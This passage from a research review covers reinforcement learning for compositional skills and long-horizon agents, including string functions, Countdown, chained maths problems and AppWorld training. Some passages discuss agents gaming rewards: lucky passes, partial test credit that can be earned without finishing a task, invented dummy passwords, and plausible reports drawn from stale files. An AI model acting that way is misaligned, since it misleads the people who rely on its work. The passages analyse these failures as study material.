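The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target number. Reinforcement learning on the mix of string problems raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%, although the model got no reward for Countdown. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised accuracy only to about 20%. The transfer depended on earlier fine-tuning in the basic skills of Countdown, and a copy of the model without that fine-tuning failed completely.

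The reward may have partly restored an ability that the original model had and lost during the earlier fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 116,000 solutions to single-function problems may have taught the model to apply one function and stop. Testing the original model on nested functions, with the definitions in the prompt, would show how much of the ability it already had.

### Starting with three parts instead of two

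A result in *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) seems to contradict this. The problems use arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 10, and arbitrary symbols stand for the numbers. A two-part problem might state that multiplying an unknown by 5 gives 5, and that adding the first unknown to a second gives 1. The first unknown is 1, so the second is 0. A model that gets the first wrong will usually get the second wrong too.

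Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, each on its own set of example solutions. One set included two-part problems, and the other contained only separate problems of two to five arithmetic steps. They then trained both models with reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. The model that had seen two-part examples improved substantially, but the other didn't improve, although it had the skills for each part. The researchers conclude that reward can extend the skill of combining to longer chains but doesn't teach it from scratch, and they point out that this is in tension with the string experiments.

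The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the teams rewarded different things. Yuan and colleagues rewarded two-part problems, which their starting model could often solve given enough attempts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with problems of three or more parts. They also used a smaller model and 1,024 training problems instead of 50,000. To settle the matter, someone would have to take their model trained without composed examples and reward it on two-part problems.

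A later experiment with string functions shows how much the starting point can matter. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained directly with reinforcement learning on chains of four functions stayed below 3% accuracy, even after 80 million tokens. Training first on composed examples brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50% with half the token budget. On chains of functions that leave the string's length unchanged, accuracy was about 48% after the examples and 61% after reinforcement learning. Most of the final accuracy therefore came from the examples.

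### Whether the parts must come first

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* varies which parts a model knows before reinforcement learning. Its questions are about invented people. For example, a question might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a newspaper's new editor. The model must read in the prompt who the editor is, then recall facts about that person from its training. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B on recall alone, on reading alone, on both separately, or on a small sample of questions that require both together. All the copies then had the same reinforcement learning on 12,800 of these combined questions.

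The copy with both skills improved from 35% to 73% on question patterns that the training data covered. It improved from 24% to 51% on questions with a relation that no practice question had used, such as who advised whom. Copies with only one of the skills improved much less.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* also tests a version of subtask training. One copy of the model learned both skills by fine-tuning, then received rewards for answering more recall questions and more reading questions, but never for combining the two skills. It scored 28% on the familiar combined patterns, no better than after fine-tuning alone. Rewarding it for combined questions afterwards raised its score to 74%, about the same as the copy that had skipped the extra practice. The extra rewards for separate skills therefore did not replace rewards for combining them, or make those later rewards more effective.

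The paper calls mastery of the separate skills a strict prerequisite, but its results with another model, Llama-3.2-1B, don't fully support that. Llama scored 84% on familiar patterns when it was fine-tuned on combined questions and then rewarded for them, compared with 75% when it learned the separate skills first. Learning the separate skills first was better only on questions with new relations, where Llama scored 37% instead of 17%.

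In a harder test using mathematics, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025, *OMEGA*) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of skills, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and finding the roots of a polynomial. They then tested the model on problems that needed both skills, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. The model became much better at each skill, but in almost all cases the improvement didn't reliably carry over to the combined problems.

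This agrees with the gap between single operations and sequences in the data-structure study. But *OMEGA* deliberately uses problems that require a model to fuse two methods rather than apply one after the other, which is harder than passing a string between functions. The model also received no reward for combined problems, so the result is weak evidence about whether such a reward would have taught it to fuse the methods.

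### Structures that stay fragile

Even when reward teaches a model to combine parts, some arrangements remain harder than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained Qwen2.5 models on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers and sorted the solutions by structure. A balanced solution splits the numbers evenly, as in (6 + 2) × (5 − 2) = 24. A right-heavy solution puts the complicated part last, as in 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24, so the model has to write "8 ÷" before it has written the expression to divide by.

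The models learned to solve kinds of puzzles they had not practised. Within 32 attempts, they solved 68 to 75% of puzzles with five numbers and 41 to 45% of those with six. They also learned to use a family of structures that the researchers had removed from the training puzzles. The starting model could write expressions with those structures, but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them.

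Balanced solutions became reliable first, and right-heavy ones, in which the complicated part comes last, remained less reliable. When the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) gave a four-number solution whose last operation was a division, it was correct 88% of the time if the solution was balanced, 77% if the complicated part came first and 61% if it came last. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 91%, 83% and 80%. With subtraction instead of division, the larger model did slightly better when the complicated part came last. The weakness may therefore shrink as models get larger.

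Park and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the need to look ahead. Models that learned the same puzzles by supervised fine-tuning acquired the structures in a different order, which suggests that the difficulty comes from reinforcement learning rather than the puzzles. Research projects contain many early commitments of this kind. In the bird project, the agent fixes the split and the metric long before it knows what the analysis will require. If the Countdown pattern holds there, whole-task training would teach agents to use earlier results correctly before it taught them to plan for later stages, but that is a large extrapolation from four-number sums.

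### How much the starting success rate explains

Many of these results would make sense if reward could strengthen only what the starting model sometimes does. Group-relative training needs groups with both successes and failures. With a success rate of $p$ and $G$ attempts per group, the probability of such a mixed group is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

Yuan and colleagues used groups of 16. At that size, 56% of groups are useful when the success rate is 5%, 15% when it is 1%, and 1.6% when it is 0.1%. This would explain why rewarding pairs worked in their experiment, and why rewarding chains of four from the start didn't work in *Compositional Self-Improvement*. It may also explain why the arithmetic model without composed examples learned nothing from problems with three to five parts. *OMEGA* doesn't test the idea, because its training never rewarded the combined problems.

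But the success rate can be misleading when some successes are lucky. The arithmetic problems have only 11 possible answers, so a random guess is right 9% of the time, and about half of all groups of eight guesses would include at least one right answer. Rewarding those lucky guesses doesn't teach the model how to solve the problem.

Another experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues seems to show this happening. The easiest way to find an unknown number from the result of several operations is to undo the operations from last to first. Models trained on examples that only worked forwards solved 10.7% of the longer problems before reinforcement learning and 11.0% after it, which is close to guessing. Models trained on examples that showed both directions went from 27.1% to 94.1%, mostly because they learned from the reward which direction suited which problem.

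Starting accuracy predicted the gains from reinforcement learning less well on the biography questions. The copies fine-tuned on small samples of combined questions started with about the same accuracy as the copy with both separate skills, but they gained almost nothing from reinforcement learning, while that copy roughly doubled its scores. When fine-tuning on the separate skills increased from 1,000 to 2,000 steps, starting accuracy on combined questions rose moderately, but accuracy after reinforcement learning rose sharply.

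The models may have reached equal starting scores by different methods. A model that has memorised patterns of combined questions can learn to repeat them more reliably, but this helps little with a new pattern. A model that looks up each fact in turn can use the same method on familiar and new patterns. Even so, a developer who knew only the starting scores would have predicted the wrong result. Sun and colleagues also found no consistent relation between a model's starting accuracy on a type of problem and how much it gained.

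A different problem for the idea is that training sometimes produces solutions that the starting model almost never finds. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on chains of symbol replacements, so they knew everything it had learned from. They then rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model first became more reliable at single replacements, and later began to merge several into one valid step. The trained model solved problems that the starting model rarely solved, even with far more attempts.

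They saw something similar when Qwen3-4B simplified logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model found short solutions that the starting model rarely found in 1,024. But in the symbol task, the new strategies appeared only if the earlier training had organised the single replacements into procedures that the model could later shorten.

These results fit the idea if it applies throughout training, not just at the start. Reward makes common steps more reliable, so short combinations succeed more often, and reward can then strengthen those too. What a model learns on short combinations can also help with longer ones that earned no reward, as with Yuan and colleagues' triples, the five-number puzzles and the three-part mathematics problems in *Composition-RL* (2026).

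Whether this creates a skill or amplifies one is partly a matter of definition, but the evidence suggests that a model must sometimes succeed on its training tasks by actually combining the parts. For the bird project, that favours starting with projects short enough for the agent to sometimes complete coherently. The grader also has to recognise lucky passes, such as a table copied from the stale results file that happens to show nearly the right accuracy.

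### Leaving the combining to the harness

In all these studies, the model itself has to combine the parts. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) argue in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* that the harness can do much of the combining. In many agents, the model receives the whole history of the task at every step, so on a long project it gets prompts unlike those in its training. The harness they favour, a Recursive Language Model, keeps long material outside the prompt. The model writes a short program that cuts the material into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh call of a language model and combines the answers. Each call then resembles a short, familiar task, even when the whole task is new.

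In one study, researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With the recursive harness, scores on the long versions closely followed those on the short ones. Without a harness, the model often scored higher on the short tasks but improved less on the long ones. One of the tasks requires labelling many short questions and then answering a question about the whole set. A program that does this for 32,000 tokens can work for 256,000 by making more calls.

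Access to helper models alone wasn't enough. A harness called Pi, which resembles ordinary coding agents and can also delegate work, did worse when the task had no simple solution in code. With Pi, the model learned habits such as giving helpers a fixed portion of the data to read, which failed when there was more data.

These results still depended on reinforcement learning. The model learned to write its programs by attempting short but complete tasks. The harness reduced the need to train on long tasks, but training still had to reward whole tasks.

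In an experiment closer to subtask training, Zhang and colleagues built simplified practice environments, with imitation tools and helpers, that reproduced the inputs the model would receive inside the harness on a real task. Training Qwen3.8-27B in them improved its results on eight difficult benchmarks by 26.9% on average, with about half as many tokens. Practice on artificial fragments can therefore improve performance on whole tasks if the harness handles the connections between the parts.

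This approach suits work that divides into mostly independent pieces, such as labeling each question in a list as being about a place or a person. It would also prevent some of the bird project's failures. A program could store the list of test photographs and pass it to every later stage, which would prevent the accidental reshuffle. But the agent would have to write that program, and revise it if an odd result in the analysis cast doubt on the split. The benchmarks mostly involve finding, ranking and processing information in long texts, so they don't test whether a harness can help when a late result changes what the earlier stages should have done.

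## Chained problems: building long tasks out of short ones

Real projects are hard to turn into training tasks because each one needs data, computing time and a way to grade the result. Short problems with known answers are plentiful. If a chain of short problems taught the same coherence as a real project, developers could make as many long training tasks as they wanted. The earlier experiments built such chains from artificial parts, namely string functions and data structures. Other researchers have since chained ordinary mathematics problems and tested whether the training also helped on problems that were not made by chaining.

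### Linking school mathematics problems

*H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) builds chains of problems from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. In one chain, the first problem asks how much a babysitter earns in 50 minutes at $12 an hour, which is $10. In the second, a girl is saving for a wallet whose price is set at ten times the first answer, or $100. She has half the money and her relatives give her $45, so she needs $5 more. The third problem uses that 5 as the length of a letter in pages, and asks how many pages a man writes in a year if he sends such a letter to each of two friends twice a week. The answer is 1,040, and the reward depends only on this final answer.

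The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a variant of GRPO, first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. Each stage lasted 200 updates and started from the best model from the previous stage. They compared this curriculum with three other ways to use the same amount of computing. The table shows the percentage of chains solved at each length.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
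|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Random mix of lengths | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Curriculum | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

The model trained with the curriculum and the model trained on single problems had almost the same accuracy on single problems, but the curriculum model was much more accurate on chains, much as in the data-structure study. In that study, the sequence-trained model also practised far more operations. Here both models were trained with the same amount of computing, so the one trained on single problems can't have fallen behind just because it had less practice.

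Training on a random mix of lengths left the model much worse at chains than before training, which suggests that something went wrong in that run. The result is therefore only weak evidence that lengths must come in strict order.

The curriculum also helped with unchained mathematics problems. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong secondary-school students, accuracy rose from 5.1% with no training to 10.5% with the curriculum, a factor of 2.06. Reinforcement learning on single GSM8K problems reached 6.9%, so the chains improved on ordinary training by a factor of about 1.5, though the ordinary run may have been shorter. The competition has only 30 questions, so the average score rose from about one and a half right answers to three.

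Other tests gave mixed results. The curriculum raised accuracy on logic puzzles from 22.9% to 47.1%, while training on single problems lowered it to 12.4%. On MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, accuracy reached 69.2% with the curriculum, compared with 66.2% after ordinary training and 64.2% with no training. Accuracy on geometry puzzles fell slightly.

### How much of the difficulty comes from the links

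Before training, the model solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would solve 68.5% of pairs and 56.8% of triples, but it solved only 35.1% and 20.1%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long chains need a skill of their own, such as keeping track of intermediate values. They write the probability of still being right after step $j$ as

$$s_j = p\,\sigma_j\,s_{j-1}$$

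where $p$ is the model's accuracy on single problems and $\sigma_j$ is its reliability at carrying results to depth $j$. If $\sigma_j$ is low, a model can fail most long chains even when $p$ is almost 1.

The low score on pairs may partly have a simpler cause, which is that the second problems are harder. Changing the price of the wallet replaces the second problem's original numbers, which the model may have seen in its earlier training. The new numbers may also be more awkward.

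A second experiment, with different problems and a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, makes this more plausible. The researchers linked problems from the MATH collection without changing their numbers, by describing a number in one problem as, for example, the previous answer plus 3. Before training, the model solved 74% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 54.8% of pairs and 40.5% of triples. It solved 52.6% and 29.4%. So with the original numbers, the gap almost disappears for pairs but remains for triples. The gains from the curriculum were also smaller. It raised average accuracy over chains of one to four problems from 45.5% to 50.7%, while ordinary reinforcement learning reached 47.8%.

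### Why a curriculum saves attempts

Suppose a model gets each step right 80% of the time and earns a reward only if every step is right. If errors are independent, an attempt earns a reward 33% of the time at 5 steps, 11% at 10 and about 1% at 20. Group-relative training needs groups that contain both successes and failures. With 16 attempts per group, nearly all groups contain both at 5 steps, 84% at 10 and only 17% at 20. A model that starts training at the full length may therefore go a long time with little improvement.

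A curriculum keeps rewards frequent. Suppose training on shorter chains has raised a model's accuracy to 98% on each of the first 19 steps, but it still gets the twentieth right only 80% of the time. It completes 54% of the twenty-step chains, so almost every group of 16 attempts contains both successes and failures.

Motwani and colleagues turn this into a theorem about the signal-to-noise ratio of an update, which is the size of the useful change relative to the random variation between batches. For long chains early in training, this ratio grows in proportion to $N s_h$, where $N$ is the number of attempts in the batch and $s_h$ is the chance of completing all $h$ steps. Since $s_h$ shrinks exponentially with length, training directly on chains of length $H$ needs a batch of size

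$$N=\Theta(\alpha^{-H})$$

for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The symbol $\Theta$ means "grows in proportion to". With 80% accuracy per step, a chain of 20 needs about 28 times as many attempts per update as a chain of 5.

In the curriculum, the model moves on once it gets the newest step right with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. To complete all $H$ steps with a final success rate $c$, it needs $\varepsilon$ to be about $(-\ln c)/H$. For a 50% success rate on 20 steps, each step must reach about 96.5%. Near that point failures are rare, so the batch must be large enough to include some, and its size grows as

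$$N=\Theta(1/\varepsilon)=\Theta(H)$$

The required batch grows in proportion to the length instead of exponentially. Under the same assumptions, step rewards have the same effect, because they reward early progress before the model can finish the whole task.

The theorem assumes that each depth has its own separate parameters, so practice on shorter chains cannot improve $\sigma_j$ at greater depths. It therefore assumes that single-problem training eventually hits a ceiling, and only the experiment can support that claim. The experiment also partly contradicts the assumption of separate parameters. Training only on single problems and pairs raised accuracy on chains of four from 6.7% to 12.1%, more than the small improvement on single problems can explain. This transfer makes a curriculum more attractive, because each stage prepares the model for later ones, but it weakens the theoretical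 case that practice on parts can't help with the whole.

A shortage of rewards may not fully explain why training only on chains of five failed. The untrained model solved 3.6% of those chains. If all the chains were equally hard, 44% of groups of 16 attempts would have included at least one success. But the successes probably came mostly from a few easy chains, which would make the actual share lower.

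A curriculum may not need many long examples. Motwani and colleagues compared two training sets. One had 100 problems at each length from one to four, and the other had 175 single problems and only 50 chains of four. Accuracy on chains of four was about the same (16.6% and 16.1%), but the second run used 24% more training tokens. The extra training would be worthwhile where long tasks cost much more to build than to attempt. Developers of research agents can also extend the time limit on a task instead of making the task longer.

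### What a correct final answer reveals about the middle

*Composition-RL* addresses the opposite problem, that training tasks become too easy. During training on 12,000 mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B soon solved about three quarters of them on every attempt, which left only about 3,000 it could still learn from. The method joins two easy problems to make a harder one. For example, the first problem might ask for $X$, the sum of the values of $n$ that satisfy $|2n-7|=3$. The answer is 7. The second problem then uses $Y$ in place of the number 1 and defines $Y$ as 6 less than $X$.

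The researchers trained models on pairs of problems, tested them on chains of three, and compared them with models that had the same number of updates on single problems. At 4 billion parameters, the model trained on pairs scored 69.4% and the one trained on single problems scored 40.3%. At 30 billion, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%. Some of the apparent gain at 30 billion may come from a weak comparison run, since a 14-billion-parameter model trained on single problems scored 70.1%. Attempts at pairs are also likely to be longer, and matching the number of updates doesn't correct for that.

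The paper's explanation is that a reward for the final answer also supervises the intermediate one, even though the grader checks only the final answer. A model that gets $X$ wrong will use the wrong $Y$ and almost always give a wrong final answer. Only 0.43% of the attempts the researchers analysed combined a correct final answer with a wrong intermediate value. The model also got the intermediate value right more often as training went on.

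This is weaker than a true step reward. An attempt that finds $X$ correctly but gets the second problem wrong receives no credit for the first, and training discourages both halves. The low rate of lucky passes also depends on the researchers having built each pair so that the second problem needs the first answer.

Two controls help separate the effect of the link from the effect of the extra length. The researchers averaged accuracy over six benchmarks of ordinary questions, mostly in mathematics and science. Training on single problems gave 28.1%, and training on linked pairs gave 30.3%. Training on the same pairs without the link gave 24.8%. When the researchers kept the link but supplied the intermediate value, so that the model didn't have to find it, the average was 28.0%. This second control resembles a subtask exercise with a tidy results file, and it was no better than training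 on single problems. The differences are only a few points, but they suggest that the model benefited from having to produce a value and then rely on it.

Chaining also made problems the model had already mastered useful for training again. The researchers took a partly trained model and kept only the 7,200 problems it solved on every attempt. Training on these problems one at a time, with up to 32 attempts sampled per problem to find a failure, raised the benchmark average by 0.4 points, while training on the same problems joined into pairs raised it by 2.7 points.

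Longer chains were not better by themselves, since training only on triples gave an average of 29.8%, slightly below the average for pairs. Training on singles and then pairs gave 34.4%, and adding triples after that gave 36.4%. Each stage continued from the one before, so some of this improvement may come from longer training, but it still fits the curriculum results on GSM8K.

### The case for teaching the parts first

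Both curricula build up to longer chains, which could suggest that the parts are worth training separately. *PilotRL* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained agents for text-based tasks such as household chores and word games. The agent writes a plan, acts on it and revises it as results come in. The first stage of training emphasised following plans written by another model, DeepSeek-V3. The second emphasised writing good plans, and the third rewarded only correct formatting and the end result. Averaged over three models, agents trained in this order scored 69.6, compared with 67.3 when all the rewards were used from the start and 68.5 when the first two stages were swapped.

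The first two stages also rewarded the result of the complete task, so the comparison tests which skill to emphasise first while the agent practises whole tasks, rather than the effect of training each skill in isolation. In another run, Lu and colleagues trained the planner and the executor as separate models, with no final stage to coordinate them, and the average fell to 65.7. This run was closer to training parts in isolation, although the separate models and the missing stage could each be responsible for the drop. DeepSeek-V3 simulated the environments during training, helped to set the rewards and judged the final tests, so differences of one or two points are too small to rely on.

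*ProST* (2025) tests a gradual form of imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning. The researchers collected successful attempts at tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, and divided each attempt into subtasks. Small models first learned to imitate a few early subtasks, and each later round of training added more until it covered the whole attempt. Models with 14 billion parameters completed 42.3% of test tasks when trained this way, compared with 35.7% when they imitated whole attempts from the start and 34.5% when each round used a random selection.

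But the reverse order, starting with everything and removing subtasks, also did fairly well at 39.9%. Part of the benefit may come from varying what the model practises rather than gradually lengthening the tasks. On a stricter measure, which requires success on every task in a scenario, the gradual approach and full imitation both scored 26.8%. On harder tasks with unfamiliar apps, the gradual approach raised the score from 12.5% to 17.8% for one family of models but only from 13.7% to 14.1% for another.

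The model saw each of these subtasks together with the history that led up to it, and the training didn't score subtasks it had not yet introduced. *ProST* therefore supports building up to whole tasks gradually, at least in imitation learning.

Only StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes substantial training on separate skills. StepFun, a Chinese AI company, built a 32-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and writes research reports. StepFun argues that because the number of possible token sequences grows exponentially with length, an agent that learns by choosing one token at a time would rarely produce good research by chance. If the agent has already learned to plan, search for information, check its work and write reports, it can explore combinations of these larger actions instead. However, the best strategy may lie outside those combinations. StepFun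 therefore tries to minimise the sum of two errors, one from excluding good strategies and the other from the difficulty of learning with those that remain.

To teach planning, StepFun took finished reports, removed their detailed results and had a model work out the assignment and plan that could have led to each report. It then had agents attempt the assignments and discarded successful attempts that strayed far from the plan. This filter selects for keeping later work consistent with an early plan, which is one part of coherence. It might also teach an agent to stick to a plan it should revise.

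After this early training, StepFun fine-tuned the model on complete task attempts so that it learned to combine the skills. It then used reinforcement learning on whole research tasks, with a reward at the end for how well the report met a checklist. The finished agent scored 61.4 on ResearchRubrics, a benchmark of research tasks, which was comparable to OpenAI's and Google's research agents at the time. Because the agent went through every stage of training, the score can't show how much the separate skills contributed. StepFun's argument, like the experiment on recall and reading in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, supports training skills in isolation as preparation for whole tasks. It doesn't support replacing practice on whole tasks with isolated training.

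### What a chain leaves out

The chains in these experiments are short compared with real projects. Motwani and colleagues allowed at most 1,536 tokens, or two to three pages of text, for a chain of five problems. Their trained model improved only a little on tests with much more material. Accuracy rose from 35.0% to 37.9% on questions about long documents, and from 16.0% to 18.7% on a test that requires following links between random codes.

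A chain also gives the model little chance to drift from its goal. The last problem has a numerical answer, and a model that loses track of the question will usually get it wrong. In the bird project, however, the agent can forget about the rare species and still produce a complete, plausible report on average accuracy.

A chain also doesn't leave behind files that can go out of date. The babysitter's pay has one value, which every later problem uses. A research agent that reruns its classifier, however, has two results files and must work out which tables and conclusions depended on the old one.

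Finally, mistakes in a chain show up quickly. If the babysitter's pay is wrong, the page count will almost certainly be wrong too, and the attempt earns no reward. But a bad split of the bird photographs doesn't make the later stages fail, and a reward for accuracy would even reinforce it. The only clue may be a suspiciously good result much later, when fixing the problem means repeating most of the work.

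Researchers could build some of this into chains. For example, a line near the end might correct the babysitter's hourly wage, so the model has to work out which of its answers to change. A research agent would have a harder task, because it would have to discover such an error itself.

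## AppWorld: rewarding only the finished task

AppWorld is closer to a real project than the chained mathematics problems because an agent's actions change data that its later actions have to work with and can contradict. It simulates nine everyday apps, such as email, payments, shopping and a phone. The agent receives a request from one of about 100 fictional users. It writes Python code, runs it, reads the output and writes more, often for dozens of turns. When the agent declares the task finished, a program checks the final state of the apps with tests that the agent never sees.

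Several groups have trained agents on complete AppWorld tasks, with rewards based only on how many of those tests they passed or whether they passed all of them. The agents improved greatly, so training with an outcome reward can work even when attempts last forty turns or more. But none of these experiments compared the agents with one trained on separate stages, so they don't show that whole-task training was necessary. Part of the improvement probably came from learning how the apps work.

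### What the tests check

In one task, the user wants to send roommates a reminder for each payment request they have left unanswered for at least 30 days. The agent has to identify the roommates, log in to the payment app, list the requests, select the overdue ones sent to roommates, and send the reminders. If the list of roommates, an artifact of the first step, is wrong, every later step can run without an error and the reminders can still go to the wrong people.

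Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, explain that the tests check whether the requested changes happened, whether anything else changed, and whether the agent's final answer is right, if the task asks for one. The check for other changes matters for coherence. An agent that took the shortcut of reminding everyone would make all the requested changes, so it would pass a test that checked only for those.

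AppWorld has 90 training tasks, 168 normal test tasks and 417 challenge tasks. The challenge tasks need more complex sequences of actions and include apps that never appear in training. Unless stated otherwise, the AppWorld scores below are the percentage of normal test tasks on which the agent passed every test.

### Fewer assumptions, more persistence

Chen and colleagues at Apple trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 72 of the easier tasks with a method called LOOP. The model makes six attempts at each task, and the update compares each attempt's reward with the average of the other five. The reward comes only at the end and equals the fraction of tests passed, so a half-finished task still gets partial reward.

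The model's score rose from 39.2% to 71.3%, and from 21.0% to 45.7% on the challenge tasks. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model with no training on AppWorld, scored 61.9% and 36.7%. Fine-tuning the model to imitate its own successful attempts reached 47.9%, or 58.3% when the researchers repeated the process in rounds.

Chen and colleagues also counted how the agent's behaviour changed on a separate set of development tasks.

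| Behaviour | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| "Assume" or "assuming", per attempt | 0.68 | 0.024 |
| "Dummy", per attempt | 0.18 | 0.029 |
| Giving up after a failed call to an app | 0.23 | 0.076 |
| Errors when running code, per turn | 0.23 | 0.082 |
| Submitting several blocks of code at once, per turn | 0.080 | 0.013 |
| Looking up an app's documentation, per attempt | 3.0 | 4.7 |

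These counts come closer to measuring coherence than success rates do. On the reminder task, the untrained agent assumed that the user's roommates were the same people as the user's friends in the payment app, so it reminded the wrong people. Early in training, agents generally didn't revisit such assumptions, and some of the resulting mistakes came much later in the attempt. The trained agent searched the phone's contacts for roommates first. The word "dummy" usually marked a password that the agent made up instead of looking up the real one, which also gave later steps a bad input.

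An agent can make assumptions without writing "assuming", so a thirtyfold drop in the word doesn't establish an equal drop in assumptions. Most of the changes also prevent bad artifacts rather than repair them. The trained agent was more likely to persist after an error message, but a wrong list of roommates doesn't produce one, and we can't tell from the counts whether the agent would notice that it had already made such a list.

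After training, the agent succeeded in 98 of 100 attempts at one task. It had not simply memorised a script, since 94 of those successes used a unique sequence of calls. Some attempts started from the contacts and others from the payment app's feed.

### How many attempts a hard task needs

Chen and colleagues left out the hardest training tasks. Other groups added step rewards, expert demonstrations or libraries of saved skills, because small models seemed to stop improving when rewarded only for the outcome. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explore More, Drift Less* that two faults in the usual training method cause this plateau, and that outcome reward works well once they are fixed.

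One fault is making too few attempts at each task. As in the puzzle experiments, a group of attempts is informative only if it contains both successes and failures. The researchers call the probability of getting such a group "signal coverage", which is $1-p^n-(1-p)^n$ for $n$ attempts that each succeed with probability $p$.

For a hard task with $p=0.05$, the $p^n$ term is negligible. With eight attempts, the chance that all fail is $0.95^8$, or 66%, so 34% of groups are informative. With 32 attempts, the chance that all fail drops to 19%, and 81% of groups are informative. A developer can also work backwards from a target coverage $\tau$ to the group size:

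$$n\gtrsim\frac{\ln(1-\tau)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

A target of 80% at $p=0.05$ needs about 32 attempts.

Small groups also give noisier signals, even when they are informative. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65, and each failure gets about −0.38. The update then depends mostly on the one successful attempt and reinforces any detours or lucky guesses in it. At a success rate of $p=0.05$, about 83% of informative groups of eight contain exactly one success, compared with 40% of informative groups of 32.

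By the same formula, though, splitting a fixed number of attempts into smaller groups can produce more informative groups. Four groups of eight, on four equally hard tasks, contain 1.3 informative groups on average, while one group of 32 contains 0.8. The case for large groups is stronger when there are few tasks, as in AppWorld. Pu and colleagues put all 90 training tasks into every update, so they could add attempts to an update only by making the groups bigger.

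### Policy drift

Pu and colleagues call the other fault policy drift. Each update relies on training attempts that represent what the model currently does. With only 90 tasks, training has to return to each one many times, and the attempts can stop matching the model's current behavior. The researchers describe four causes and a remedy for each.

Repeated rewards for the same tasks make the model's choices less varied, until it stops trying alternatives. A small penalty for moving away from the starting model's probabilities counters this. Each update also makes the model different from the one that produced the current batch of attempts, so the researchers collect a new batch before updating again.

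Another cause is averaging over tokens within each attempt before averaging across attempts, which makes a token in a forty-turn attempt count a quarter as much as one in a ten-turn attempt. In long attempts, the agent often finds and fixes a mistake, so this weighting weakens the reward for repair. Averaging over all the tokens in the batch avoids the problem. Finally, partial credit can teach the model to pass some tests in ways that don't lead to a finished task, so Pu and colleagues gave a reward of 1 if every test passed and 0 otherwise.

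The researchers trained Qwen3-14B with this method, called CANOPY, for 90 updates with 32 attempts per task. Attempts averaged 42.5 turns. The trained model scored 79.5% under its training limits of 50 turns and about 32,000 tokens. With twice the turns and nearly twice the tokens, it averaged 83.2%, and 66.1% on the challenge tasks. The untrained model scored 32.4% and 19.7% under the same larger limits. A single run submitted to the public leaderboard scored 86.9% and 67.6%, the highest entry as of February 2026.

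Larger models can do about as well without this training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 83.9% with an ordinary agent harness, so skills from broader training can substitute for practice on AppWorld.

Pu and colleagues also claim that training gave the model new abilities, because the trained model scored higher in one attempt than the untrained model did in its best of four (58.9%). Four attempts are too few to show this, since the untrained model might catch up with more. In the string-function experiments, researchers checked for this by comparing models over as many as 1,024 attempts.

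The same approach worked on software repair. Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 5,639 tasks from public code repositories and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from other repositories. The share of issues it fixed rose from 31.3% to 47.9%. They used groups of 16 and a small penalty for attempts that produced nothing to test. They limit their conclusion to tasks whose results a program can check, and don't extend it to open-ended research.

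### Which parts of the method mattered

To see what each choice contributed, Pu and colleagues retrained the AppWorld model with one change at a time.

| Change | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | |
| Partial credit for passing some tests | 77.7 | −1.8 |
| Averaging within each attempt first | 74.1 | −5.4 |
| Leaving out the hardest tasks | 73.5 | −6.0 |
| No penalty for moving away from the starting model | 72.5 | −7.0 |
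| Groups of 8 instead of 32 | 63.1 | −16.4 |
| Two updates per batch instead of one | 62.1 | −17.4 |

Each row is a single training run, so the smaller differences may be luck. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents rewarded only for the outcome on AppWorld, with three runs for each of several methods and model sizes. The standard deviation between repeated runs ranged from 0.6 to 5.6 points.

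The two largest differences are harder to dismiss, but in both cases more than one thing changed between runs. The run with groups of eight made a quarter as many attempts, so it may have done worse because it had less practice. Pu and colleagues call a comparison with equal numbers of attempts the most important missing test of their claim. The run with two updates per batch introduced old data, but it also made twice as many updates, each from half as many attempts.

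Results from other groups conflict with parts of this account. In the closest comparison by Chen and colleagues, making several updates per batch did not lower the score, which was 61.9% compared with 59.0% for one update. They also found that a penalty for moving away from the starting model slightly lowered scores. Ma and colleagues reached 72.8% with ordinary GRPO in groups of eight, using a smaller but newer model and far fewer attempts than Pu and colleagues made even in their small-group run.

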